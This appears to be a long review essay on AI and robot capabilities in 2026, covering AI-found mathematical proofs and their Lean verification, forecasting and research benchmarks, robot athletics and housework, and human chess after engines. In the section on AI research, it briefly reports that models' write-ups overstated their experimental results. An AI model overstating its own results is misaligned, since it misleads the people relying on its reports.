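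In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. The model fully solved about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, none of which mathematicians had solved.

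The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result on average. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding solutions to an earlier batch of ten problems cost about $2,000 in total. That figure excludes the work people did to help turn the arguments into manuscripts.

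*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That was more than were solved in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Mentions measure fame better than difficulty, but many strong mathematicians have tried to solve the famous problems.

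Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI's strength in mathematics does not lie mainly in finding counterexamples.

The suspicion that the models recombine known techniques is better founded. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he recognized one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and recalled a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If so, much of what human mathematicians do is also finding unexpected uses for old tricks.

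Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it was reasonable to ask whether AI had been solving famous problems that happened to suit it, until the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. That was the problem people had most often named in advance as the one to watch. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week earlier had still expected it to remain unsolved until 2035.

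### How the Riemann proof was found and checked

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out regularly enough that a formula can predict roughly how many lie below any number *x*. The zeros of a function called the zeta function determine how far the true count can stray from the prediction. Riemann hypothesized that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the count strays by at most about *x*^(1/2), ignoring smaller factors.

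AI systems made partial progress first. In August, Anthropic had a research version of Claude try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing region. When estimating the number of primes below 10^16, the 7/8 bound limits the error to roughly 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 100 million.

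On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the proof descends from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used on a similar problem about curves over finite number systems. The method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 100, for example, has at most 100 zeros, where a zero of multiplicity ten counts as ten. If you can construct such a polynomial with a zero of multiplicity ten at every point you want to count, there can be at most ten points.

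Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain's length grows as the square root of the length of the sum over primes. Alpöge had set the direction and found the right setting for the argument, but he says Claude far outpaced him toward the end.

A version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He released 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean's small core, called the kernel, tests every step against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to read the code to know that the conclusion follows. People do have to make sure that it is the right conclusion and that nothing in the code has fooled the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*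 (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the library's statement and found that they matched exactly.
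4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running his own checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

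Checking that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended still takes human judgment. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was short and already in the library. Four days after the October release, when Leech and colleagues wrote about it, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Maier notes that two days after the release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end. By then Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it left thirteen necessary steps unproved. Much work remains, but humans needn't do it, since a reader who wants to understand the proof has little reason to care whether a person or a machine wrote the explanation.

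### Forecasting, research and freelance projects

Elsewhere the comparison with skilled people is closer, and on some tests people were well ahead.

Forecasting questions also have clear answers, though they arrive late. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

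In research, AI's results depend on which part of the work the test covers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments. An AI model designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, and the model drew the conclusions. The study compared the model with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. Someone outside the 24 might have done better, but the best of 24 experts is a much harder standard than the average expert.

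Models did worse when they had to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked them to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The standard was hard because the human method was a known success, and most researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to match it too.

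The widest gap comes from an older test of paid work, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). *Remote Labor Index* collected 240 projects in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. Each project had a brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared an AI agent's version with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

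That score dates from October 2025 and is a poor guide to what models could do by the end of 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. This was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That is more than twice the length of the median freelance project, but METR's tasks are largely software, while many freelance projects involve design, audio or video.

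The Remote Labor Index also doesn't compare AI with the best people. The freelancers were experienced, averaging 2,341 hours of work through the platform Upwork, but each project has only one human version, and a second freelancer wouldn't always match it. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required dealing with other people, so their results concern the quality of the finished work and can't show whether clients would rather deal with a human.

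### Why proofs came first

A cheap, reliable check lets a system succeed even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts works is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

and Lean can pick out the one that does. An AI with a 2% chance of designing an acceptable logo would probably also produce a good one somewhere among 200, but somebody would have to look through them. Mazeika and colleagues had to use human evaluators because no automated system could judge the projects well enough.

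Long tasks leave more room for mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step project without error only 36% of the time. This may help explain why the agents of 2025 failed at nearly all the freelance projects, even though other research that Mazeika and colleagues cite found AI close to human level on tasks such as writing and web search. But length can't be a decisive obstacle, because the Riemann proof is very long. Lean can reject a faulty step before anyone builds on it, whereas an early mistake in an architect's drawings may go unnoticed until the client sees them.

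Epoch AI's test shows that a measurable goal isn't always enough. A model could find out how well a training method worked, but each trial used part of an experimental budget, so it couldn't freely try thousands of ideas.

People had also chosen the mathematical questions. Mathematicians had already stated, but not solved, the problems in OpenAI's October release, and Alpöge had been preparing to work on the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. In August 2026 OpenAI's Noam Brown said its model was not posing interesting new conjectures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. No program can verify that a question is interesting, and mathematicians may take decades to find out. The *TasteVal* results suggest that AI can choose well what to investigate next, at least once someone has set the problem.

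None of these difficulties depends on whether the performer is human. A client who rejects a machine's floor plan because the stairs lead nowhere would reject the same plan from a human architect.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. The survey question was about an AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labor. This threshold is easier to reach than HLMI, which covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

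The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047. The 2026 panel therefore expected an easier milestone no sooner than AI researchers in 2023 had expected HLMI. The panel included economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists, which may explain some of the difference.

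On narrower questions, experts have often underestimated the pace of progress. The same panel forecast METR's time horizon at a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

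An earlier survey round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked about a set of 15 hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because that score meant solving five problems, and earlier models had solved three between them.

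Errors like these are a reason to expect the general milestone sooner than the panel did, but they don't show how much sooner. The benchmarks measure software work, where a program can often test the answer. The general milestone requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation where AI takes longest to succeed.

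## Running, table tennis and household work

"Any task" includes running, wiring a house and folding shirts. Robots improved quickly but very unevenly at physical tasks in 2025 and 2026. They outran the fastest humans but were still slower or less reliable than an ordinary adult at most household jobs.

### Why movement is harder than mathematics

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. When a computer first beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, a person still had to move its pieces. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), a post by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, partly explains this by evolution. People evolved to handle objects, which our ancestors did every day, but not to do calculus, so we underestimate how difficult handling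 objects is.

A lack of data is the other part of the explanation. Language models learn from text, and people rarely write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because most people already know how and few could put it into words. Developers therefore have to collect records of movement, often by steering a robot through the same short task hundreds of times. Physical Intelligence trained two models on the same set of household tasks. The one that had already learned from a wide range of robot data succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while the other, an ordinary model for images and text, didn't succeed at any of the tasks.

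Robots also have a poor sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the skin of a human hand, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. He describes a demonstration in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers anesthetized her fingertips, she took four times as long. Most robot hands are still two parallel jaws. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

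A robot's mistakes can also do damage, such as breaking a glass, whereas a failed attempt at a proof does no harm. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), points out that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. The review gives this difference as a main reason why delivery robots and driverless taxis reached customers before robot housekeepers did.

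A robot can also fall on someone. Today's walking humanoids balance using powerful motors, and if one falls anyway, its legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy, so the safety of small models is weak evidence that large ones are safe. Brooks advises people to stay three meters away from a full-size humanoid while it walks.

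### Running

Beijing held its first half marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. Only six of the 21 entrants finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), and the winner took two hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot called Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

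Robot sprinters improved as quickly. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in 2025, the winner of the 400 meters took 88 seconds, about twice the human record. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reported that a robot ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds in August 2026, and that another run three days later took 8.86 seconds. Both times beat Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds.

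Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that organizers gave the robots a separate course, that teams had mapped and rehearsed it, and that support crews followed behind. Only 38% of the entries ran autonomously, while people steered the rest by remote control. Lightning, which ran autonomously, crashed into a barricade and lay there until its handlers stood it up, but it still beat the human record by almost seven minutes. A second Lightning, under remote control, was about two minutes faster, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026).

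Engineers had built these robots to do little besides sprint. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimeters before the August games. Stopping was apparently not a priority, since the robot that ran 8.86 seconds hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist. Most of the sprinters on the first day also ran into the padding, and one caught fire, according to *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* (Randolph, 2026).

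Robots can now cover a known, empty course faster than any human, but they lack a runner's other abilities. Brooks told Scientific American that people see a robot perform one feat and assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. Someone who can run a half marathon can also run one in a crowd, on a route they have never seen. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots to walk, said an interesting test would be to have a robot cross a busy, unfamiliar market without hitting anyone. None of the robots in Beijing attempted anything like that.

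### Table tennis

Nobody can plan a table tennis match in advance, because the opponent tries to be unpredictable. Ace, a robot arm built by Sony AI, first played under official rules against strong humans in April 2025. It won three of five matches against elite players and lost both its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026).

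Sony then retrained Ace and gave it lighter parts and stronger motors. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists Ace's results against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Men and women have separate world rankings.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 100% |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 100% |
| Shiomi (women's), two sessions | 32 | 75%, then 100% |
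| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 100% |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 33% |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 100% |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 50% |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 0% |

Only the sessions with Hirano, Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi had outside umpires. Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She expected men with more power or better serves to break through its defense. The results support her estimate for women better than her estimate for men, since Ace lost every match to a man ranked 357th in the world at the time. Sony's own measurements show that Ace hits the ball about as fast as the professionals but can't produce their heaviest spin.

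Ace has some advantages no human player has. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) mentions nine cameras around the court. The professionals were all facing Ace for the first time, and Hirano found it hard to play an opponent whose mood she couldn't read. Some of them might do better in a rematch, although Ace could learn from the first match too.

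Ace avoided much of the data shortage because Sony could train it in simulation. A simulator needs good models of how a ball flies and bounces off the table and racket, and Sony corrected these with measurements from real matches. Simulating a crumpled towel is much harder. Sony also rewarded the system during training for getting into position early. Hirano noticed this, saying that Ace seemed to be waiting wherever she hit the ball.

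Ace would beat almost anybody, including most experts, but not the best men. The gap is in ability, and Sony has already closed much of it in a year.

### Laundry, kitchens and wiring

Household robots face almost the opposite conditions. The work requires little speed or strength, but every home is different and its contents keep moving.

Robots have made the most progress on folding laundry of these tasks. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain reported that Physical Intelligence's robots successfully folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. The robots took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Folding is easier in commercial laundries because the items are uniform. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and 99% passed the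 quality check.

The newest results come from the fall of 2026, when the company Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes it had never been in, without extra training for them. According to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), Memo folded 1,860 pieces of clothing in 121 sessions over several weeks, with no hardware failures. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how well it folded. In July, Sunday had separately reported a 99% success rate for folding in unfamiliar homes. humanoid.guide notes that the company did the evaluation itself, though the tests sound demanding and included 8XL shirts, baby clothes, blackout curtains and a child playing with Lego next to the robot.

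Robots have also improved quickly at cleaning. In February, no robot could fully clean a kitchen after a meal, a job Rivière and Denain divided into loading the dishwasher, putting things away and wiping the surfaces. Bernard (2026) reports in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* that by September, robots made by Figure had cleaned 30 San Francisco homes almost without mishap, without knowing the layouts in advance. Robots were further behind at cooking. They had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but in February none, apart from specialized kitchen appliances, had made a pasta dish or a salad from start to finish.

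Wiring a house involves several things robots do badly. An electrician works in a different building each time, pushes flexible cable through spaces nobody can see into, and can start a fire by getting a connection wrong. The nearest tests are much simpler. One robot plugged in four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs and says they are 99% reliable and as fast as people, but every pack on a production line is in the same place. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had tried to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case. The closest thing to furniture assembly was a robot that held the planks while a human put in all the screws.

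The best robots may be about as reliable as an average person at folding simple clothes, but they are slower and can do fewer of the related jobs. Speed matters less than reliability at home, because the owner can go out while the robot works. Robots still lack the ability to cook a meal or wire a house as well as a competent beginner.

### When a person is cheaper

A robot that can do a job may still be too expensive to use. Daniel Susskind argues that some robots fold laundry more productively than people but cost so much that hiring a human cleaner makes more sense. The evidence from early 2026 doesn't support his claim about productivity, since even DYNA's robot folded napkins at only about 60% of human speed. His point about cost still holds, and would apply even to a robot that folded perfectly.

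A household that pays someone $20 an hour for an hour and a half of folding each week spends $1,560 a year. *Forget the LG CLOiD* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Weave Robotics was taking orders for a laundry-folding home robot at $8,000. Used only for folding, it would pay for itself in just over five years, leaving out electricity and repairs. A Figure humanoid at $130,000 would take 83 years. The household would do better to keep paying the person unless the robot did many other chores or lasted a long time. Fragile fingers matter partly because they could keep a robot from lasting that long.

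The comparison is different when the robot is busy all day. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from shipping containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and warehouses buy it because they always have more containers to unload.

### The dispute over dexterity

Brooks, who cofounded the Roomba maker iRobot, makes the strongest case that robots will not catch up with human hands soon. When he published his argument in September 2025, Figure and Tesla planned to teach humanoid robots manual skills mainly by training them on video of people at work. They hoped that enough data would bring the same progress in manual skills that it had brought in speech recognition, image labeling and language.

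Brooks replies that those successes didn't start from raw data. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound listeners need to understand speech, and developers of speech recognition built on that work. Writing and photography had likewise put language and images into forms that people could store and send. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch or play it back. A video of a woman lighting a match leaves out what she feels through her fingertips, so on this view more video won't help. He also suspects that developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their systems typically learn which action to take for each set of sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

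He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades humanoids could take over people's manual jobs and do them just as well for less money.

Evidence against part of this argument soon appeared. The same month, Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, published a list of everyday tasks for humanoids that he thought current methods would fail at. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says he believed home robots were 15 years away. By December, Physical Intelligence's robots had used a key, spread peanut butter, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out, using cameras and simple pincers. Holson had expected some of these tasks to need force sensing and others to need many-fingered hands. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote,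 in a passage reproduced in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

A robot that succeeds about half the time still hasn't replaced anyone. Rivière and Denain add that the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person and had probably trained on those particular locks. The hardware was also inadequate for two of Holson's hardest tasks. The gripper was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules didn't allow. Progress in laundry weakens Brooks's argument less than it seems to, because Holson had already explained why folding towels takes little sense of touch. An error of a centimeter or two does no harm, and the camera shows whether the grip is good.

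One reader objected to Brooks that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds down a job. Brooks answered that she still couldn't do what many factory workers do all day, such as reaching into a bag without looking and picking out the right object. Tasks like this are now the best support for his argument, and they make up much of an electrician's work. Nobody has shown that a robot with cameras alone can do them reliably. Engineers could add better touch sensors, however, and Brooks describes promising university experiments with them. He objects to robots learning from video alone, and he expects the necessary research to take many years.

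His forecast about profit also remains unresolved. CATL's humanoids are doing real factory work, which is some evidence against his prediction of more than ten years, but that doesn't show that they save the company money. Memo's trial in 20 homes doesn't test profitability.

### Forecasts for robots

There are fewer forecasts for robots than for AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered only non-physical work. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 covers physical tasks too, but many of the AI researchers who answered may know little about robotics.

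Roboticists' estimates depend on the milestone. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that widespread use comes later. A commenter on his dexterity essay, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, called 24 months a conservative estimate for an industrial humanoid that could safely work outside a fenced-off area, which would mean late 2027. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not.

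Robots did in three months much of what Holson had thought current methods couldn't do, which is a reason to doubt forecasts that a particular skill is a long way off. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs. In August 2026, People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, was celebrating the country's robots but described housekeeping and caregiving robots as being in "the pilot and validation phase".

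## Chess after the machines won

Computers have played chess better than any human for about twenty years, so the game offers one of the longest records of what people do after machines surpass them. People have kept playing chess, and the audience for their games has grown.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

In 1988 Deep Thought, a computer from a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University, tied for first place with the grandmaster Anthony Miles at a tournament in Long Beach, California. Its designers recall in *Gary K.Kasparov* that machines weren't eligible for prize money, so Miles took the whole $10,000. Miles lost to Deep Thought in an exhibition play-off a year later.

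IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, he lost the first game, studied the program's play for weaknesses, and then won three of the other five games and drew two. He lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, although Kasparov told a conference, as Fortune (2018) reported, that people had expected the day a machine beat the strongest human to be "the dawn of artificial intelligence".

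The best humans could still compete for a few more years. In his New York Review of Books essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov writes that he drew matches in 2003 against two programs running on computers anyone could buy. By the time he wrote the essay, a $50 program for a home computer could crush most grandmasters.

For a while, a person and a program working together seemed to play the strongest chess. Kasparov promoted this kind of play, called "centaur" chess, and argued that people and machines would work best together in other jobs too. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. But as programs improved, their human partners had less to add. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in less than a day by playing against itself, then played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the best existing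 programs, without losing any. Today it isn't clear that a human partner adds anything.

Other chess programs, known as engines, kept improving. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that their new version could match the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. If he had two hours for his first 40 moves, the engine would have about seven seconds for its own 40.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. Against an opponent rated *d* points higher, a player should on average score

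1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, stood at 2804 in December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Stockfish 17.1 led the May blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines, with 3792. A gap of 988 points gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.34%, or about one draw in 150 games and no wins. The reigning champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, has a lower rating than Carlsen and should do even worse.

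These numbers are only a rough guide to the gap between engines and people, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and people earn theirs against people. Even among engines, a rating depends on the pool of opponents. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists the same version of Stockfish at 4093 points in one variant of chess and 3829 in another. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but nobody seriously doubts that the engines would win.

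### What happened to human chess

Kasparov later wrote that he had wondered whether professional tournaments would survive, whether sponsors and reporters would still care about his title matches if people thought the best player was a machine, and whether people would play chess at all. Others worried too, and he recalled "many doomsday scenarios" after his loss to Deep Blue.

None of this happened. Averre (2026) reports in *Chess is booming* that Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million members. Members played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, about 30 million a day. Many of the accounts must be dormant or duplicates, so the number of games is better evidence of chess's popularity.

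Audiences grew too. According to Play Magnus Group's *Record viewership for chess as Magnus Carlsen wins FIDE World Championship*, online viewing of the title match peaked at 260,000 people in 2018 and 613,000 in 2021. Statista's *Most popular live-streamed chess events worldwide as of April 2024* (2024) puts the peak for the 2023 match at 572,000, even though Carlsen, the game's biggest star, had given up his title and wasn't playing. Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov are now playing a match in Geneva with a prize fund of $2.5 million, although either of them would lose to a program that anyone can download for free.

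Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones. Engines didn't cause it, but their superiority evidently didn't put many new players off. The boom came more than twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, when every new player could have known that a phone plays better than the champion.

Engines have their own championship, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). It offered the best chess in the world for free, but its audience was much smaller than that of the human title match. Chessdom's *Chess bits* reported that about 229,000 users watched the first stage of TCEC's tenth season over 24 days in 2017. The human title match a year later had more viewers than that at a single moment. The TCEC figure is old, and the comparison is unfair to the engines because an opening stage draws fewer people than a final.

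### Achievement within human limits

One explanation is that spectators value a performance relative to what a person can do. A move that an engine finds in a fraction of a second can still astonish them if a tired 20-year-old finds it after five hours. Viswanathan Anand, a former champion who is now deputy president of FIDE, the international chess federation, told Averre that the title match is where everyone finds out "who's the best player on the planet". Kasparov had feared that people would stop caring about the champion once a machine was the best player, but they went on using "best player" to mean the best person.

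Rules also matter, because they keep the contest among people, but they can't create an audience by themselves. TCEC also restricts entry, admitting only engines, but it is less popular than the human championship.

But the difference in audience could also be because engine games are duller than human games. The top four engines on CCRL's list drew between 75% and 82% of their games. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish has won eleven titles in a row. A sport in which most games are drawn and the same competitor keeps winning the title would struggle for viewers even if all the competitors were human. Viewing figures for today's engines can't separate the two explanations. Somebody would have to stage a match between engines that make human-like mistakes and see whether people watched it as eagerly as a match between humans.

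### Cheating with an engine

Cheating provides a cleaner comparison because the moves can be identical. Suppose Ravi and Tom each win a tournament game with the same 30 moves. Ravi worked his out at the board, while Tom got his from a phone hidden in the toilet. Ravi's game may end up in an anthology. If the organizers catch Tom, he forfeits the game and probably faces a ban. His moves may have been better than any he could have found himself, but they don't count because he didn't choose them.

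Spectators and opponents want to see the player's own effort during the game. Professionals may legally prepare with engines for weeks and play their first 15 or 20 moves from memory, but they still have to remember the analysis, guess what the opponent has prepared, and manage alone once the game leaves the positions they prepared. The ban on outside help also covers humans, so a player would be cheating if a stronger grandmaster whispered moves to him. The treatment of Deep Thought at Long Beach is better evidence than this ban of a specifically human contest, because the machine competed openly and chose its own moves but still wasn't eligible for the prize.

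People care a great deal whether a player's moves are his own. In March 2021 the Indonesian player Irene Sukandar played Dadang Subur, whom many people suspected of cheating online, in a match meant to expose him. ChessTech's *Most watched top game* (2021) reports that 1.25 million people watched, about twice the peak for that year's title match. National interest in Indonesia must have helped, but the quality of the chess can't explain an audience that size.

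Kasparov's essay mentions a common reply to the doomsday scenarios, that people still hold footraces despite cars and bicycles. The comparison works well for the audience's interest but less well for enforcement, because everyone can see a runner get into a car, while a chess player needs only a brief signal at a critical moment. In the 2006 title match, Veselin Topalov's team objected to how often Vladimir Kramnik went to the toilet and hinted at computer help, though nobody produced proof. The problem is worse online, where players sit at home. Some of the largest prizes of 2026 were offered there, according to World Chess, a company that ranks players by prize money. If organizers could no longer tell whether a person or a computer had chosen the moves, a human title would mean little, even if the public still wanted one.

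### Rivalry, personality and history

Seeing the limits of human chess ability can't be the whole attraction, because some popular players come nowhere near them. *BlockChamps Sets Chess Viewership Record* describes a knockout tournament between eight people famous for streaming the video game Minecraft. One stream had more than 91,000 simultaneous viewers, and the total across all channels peaked above 150,000. Those viewers came to watch people they already knew. Weak players can also achieve something relative to their own ability, and two beginners can play a close game.

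The championship offers a story as well as chess. Lichess' *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026) introduces the match with a tradition that goes back to 1886 and with Gukesh's troubles since he won the title in 2024, including a last-place finish without a win at a tournament in July 2026. Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026) presents the match as the possible start of a rivalry. Stockfish also has rivals and a long record of titles, but a champion who might lose his title at 20 is easier to care about than an engine with nothing at stake.

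It's hard to say how much of the audience comes for the personalities. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the title, streamers who rebroadcast the games with their own commentary accounted for only 1.8% of viewing. Stream Hatchet, which analyzes streaming data, says a low share usually means viewers are more interested in the game than in personalities. This is weak evidence, because people watching the official broadcast may also be there for the players' personalities.

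### Who earns a living from it

Pay has improved, at least for the top players. ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026) says that professional chess once barely paid enough to live on, and that most of the world's top players are now millionaires. According to World Chess, Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa had won the most prize money in 2026 as of November 19, with $666,229. Carlsen had won $555,959.

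Most professionals earn far less than that. Sergey Karjakin, who once played Carlsen for the title, says in Life.ru's *Миллионы — только для избранных* (2026) that most players have fairly modest incomes and only a few make millions. The World Chess ranking covers 2,189 players, or about one for every 127,000 Chess.com members. Prize money excludes income from coaching, sponsorship and streaming, so more people certainly live from chess than could live from prizes alone, but they are still a tiny fraction of those who play.

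Streaming created a new kind of job, but the audience is just as concentrated. According to Stream Hatchet, people watched more than 20 million hours of three leading Twitch channels in 2022, including 12.7 million hours of Hikaru Nakamura's. Nakamura is also one of the three highest-rated players in the world. One popular streamer can entertain any number of viewers at once, so a growing audience doesn't need many more performers.

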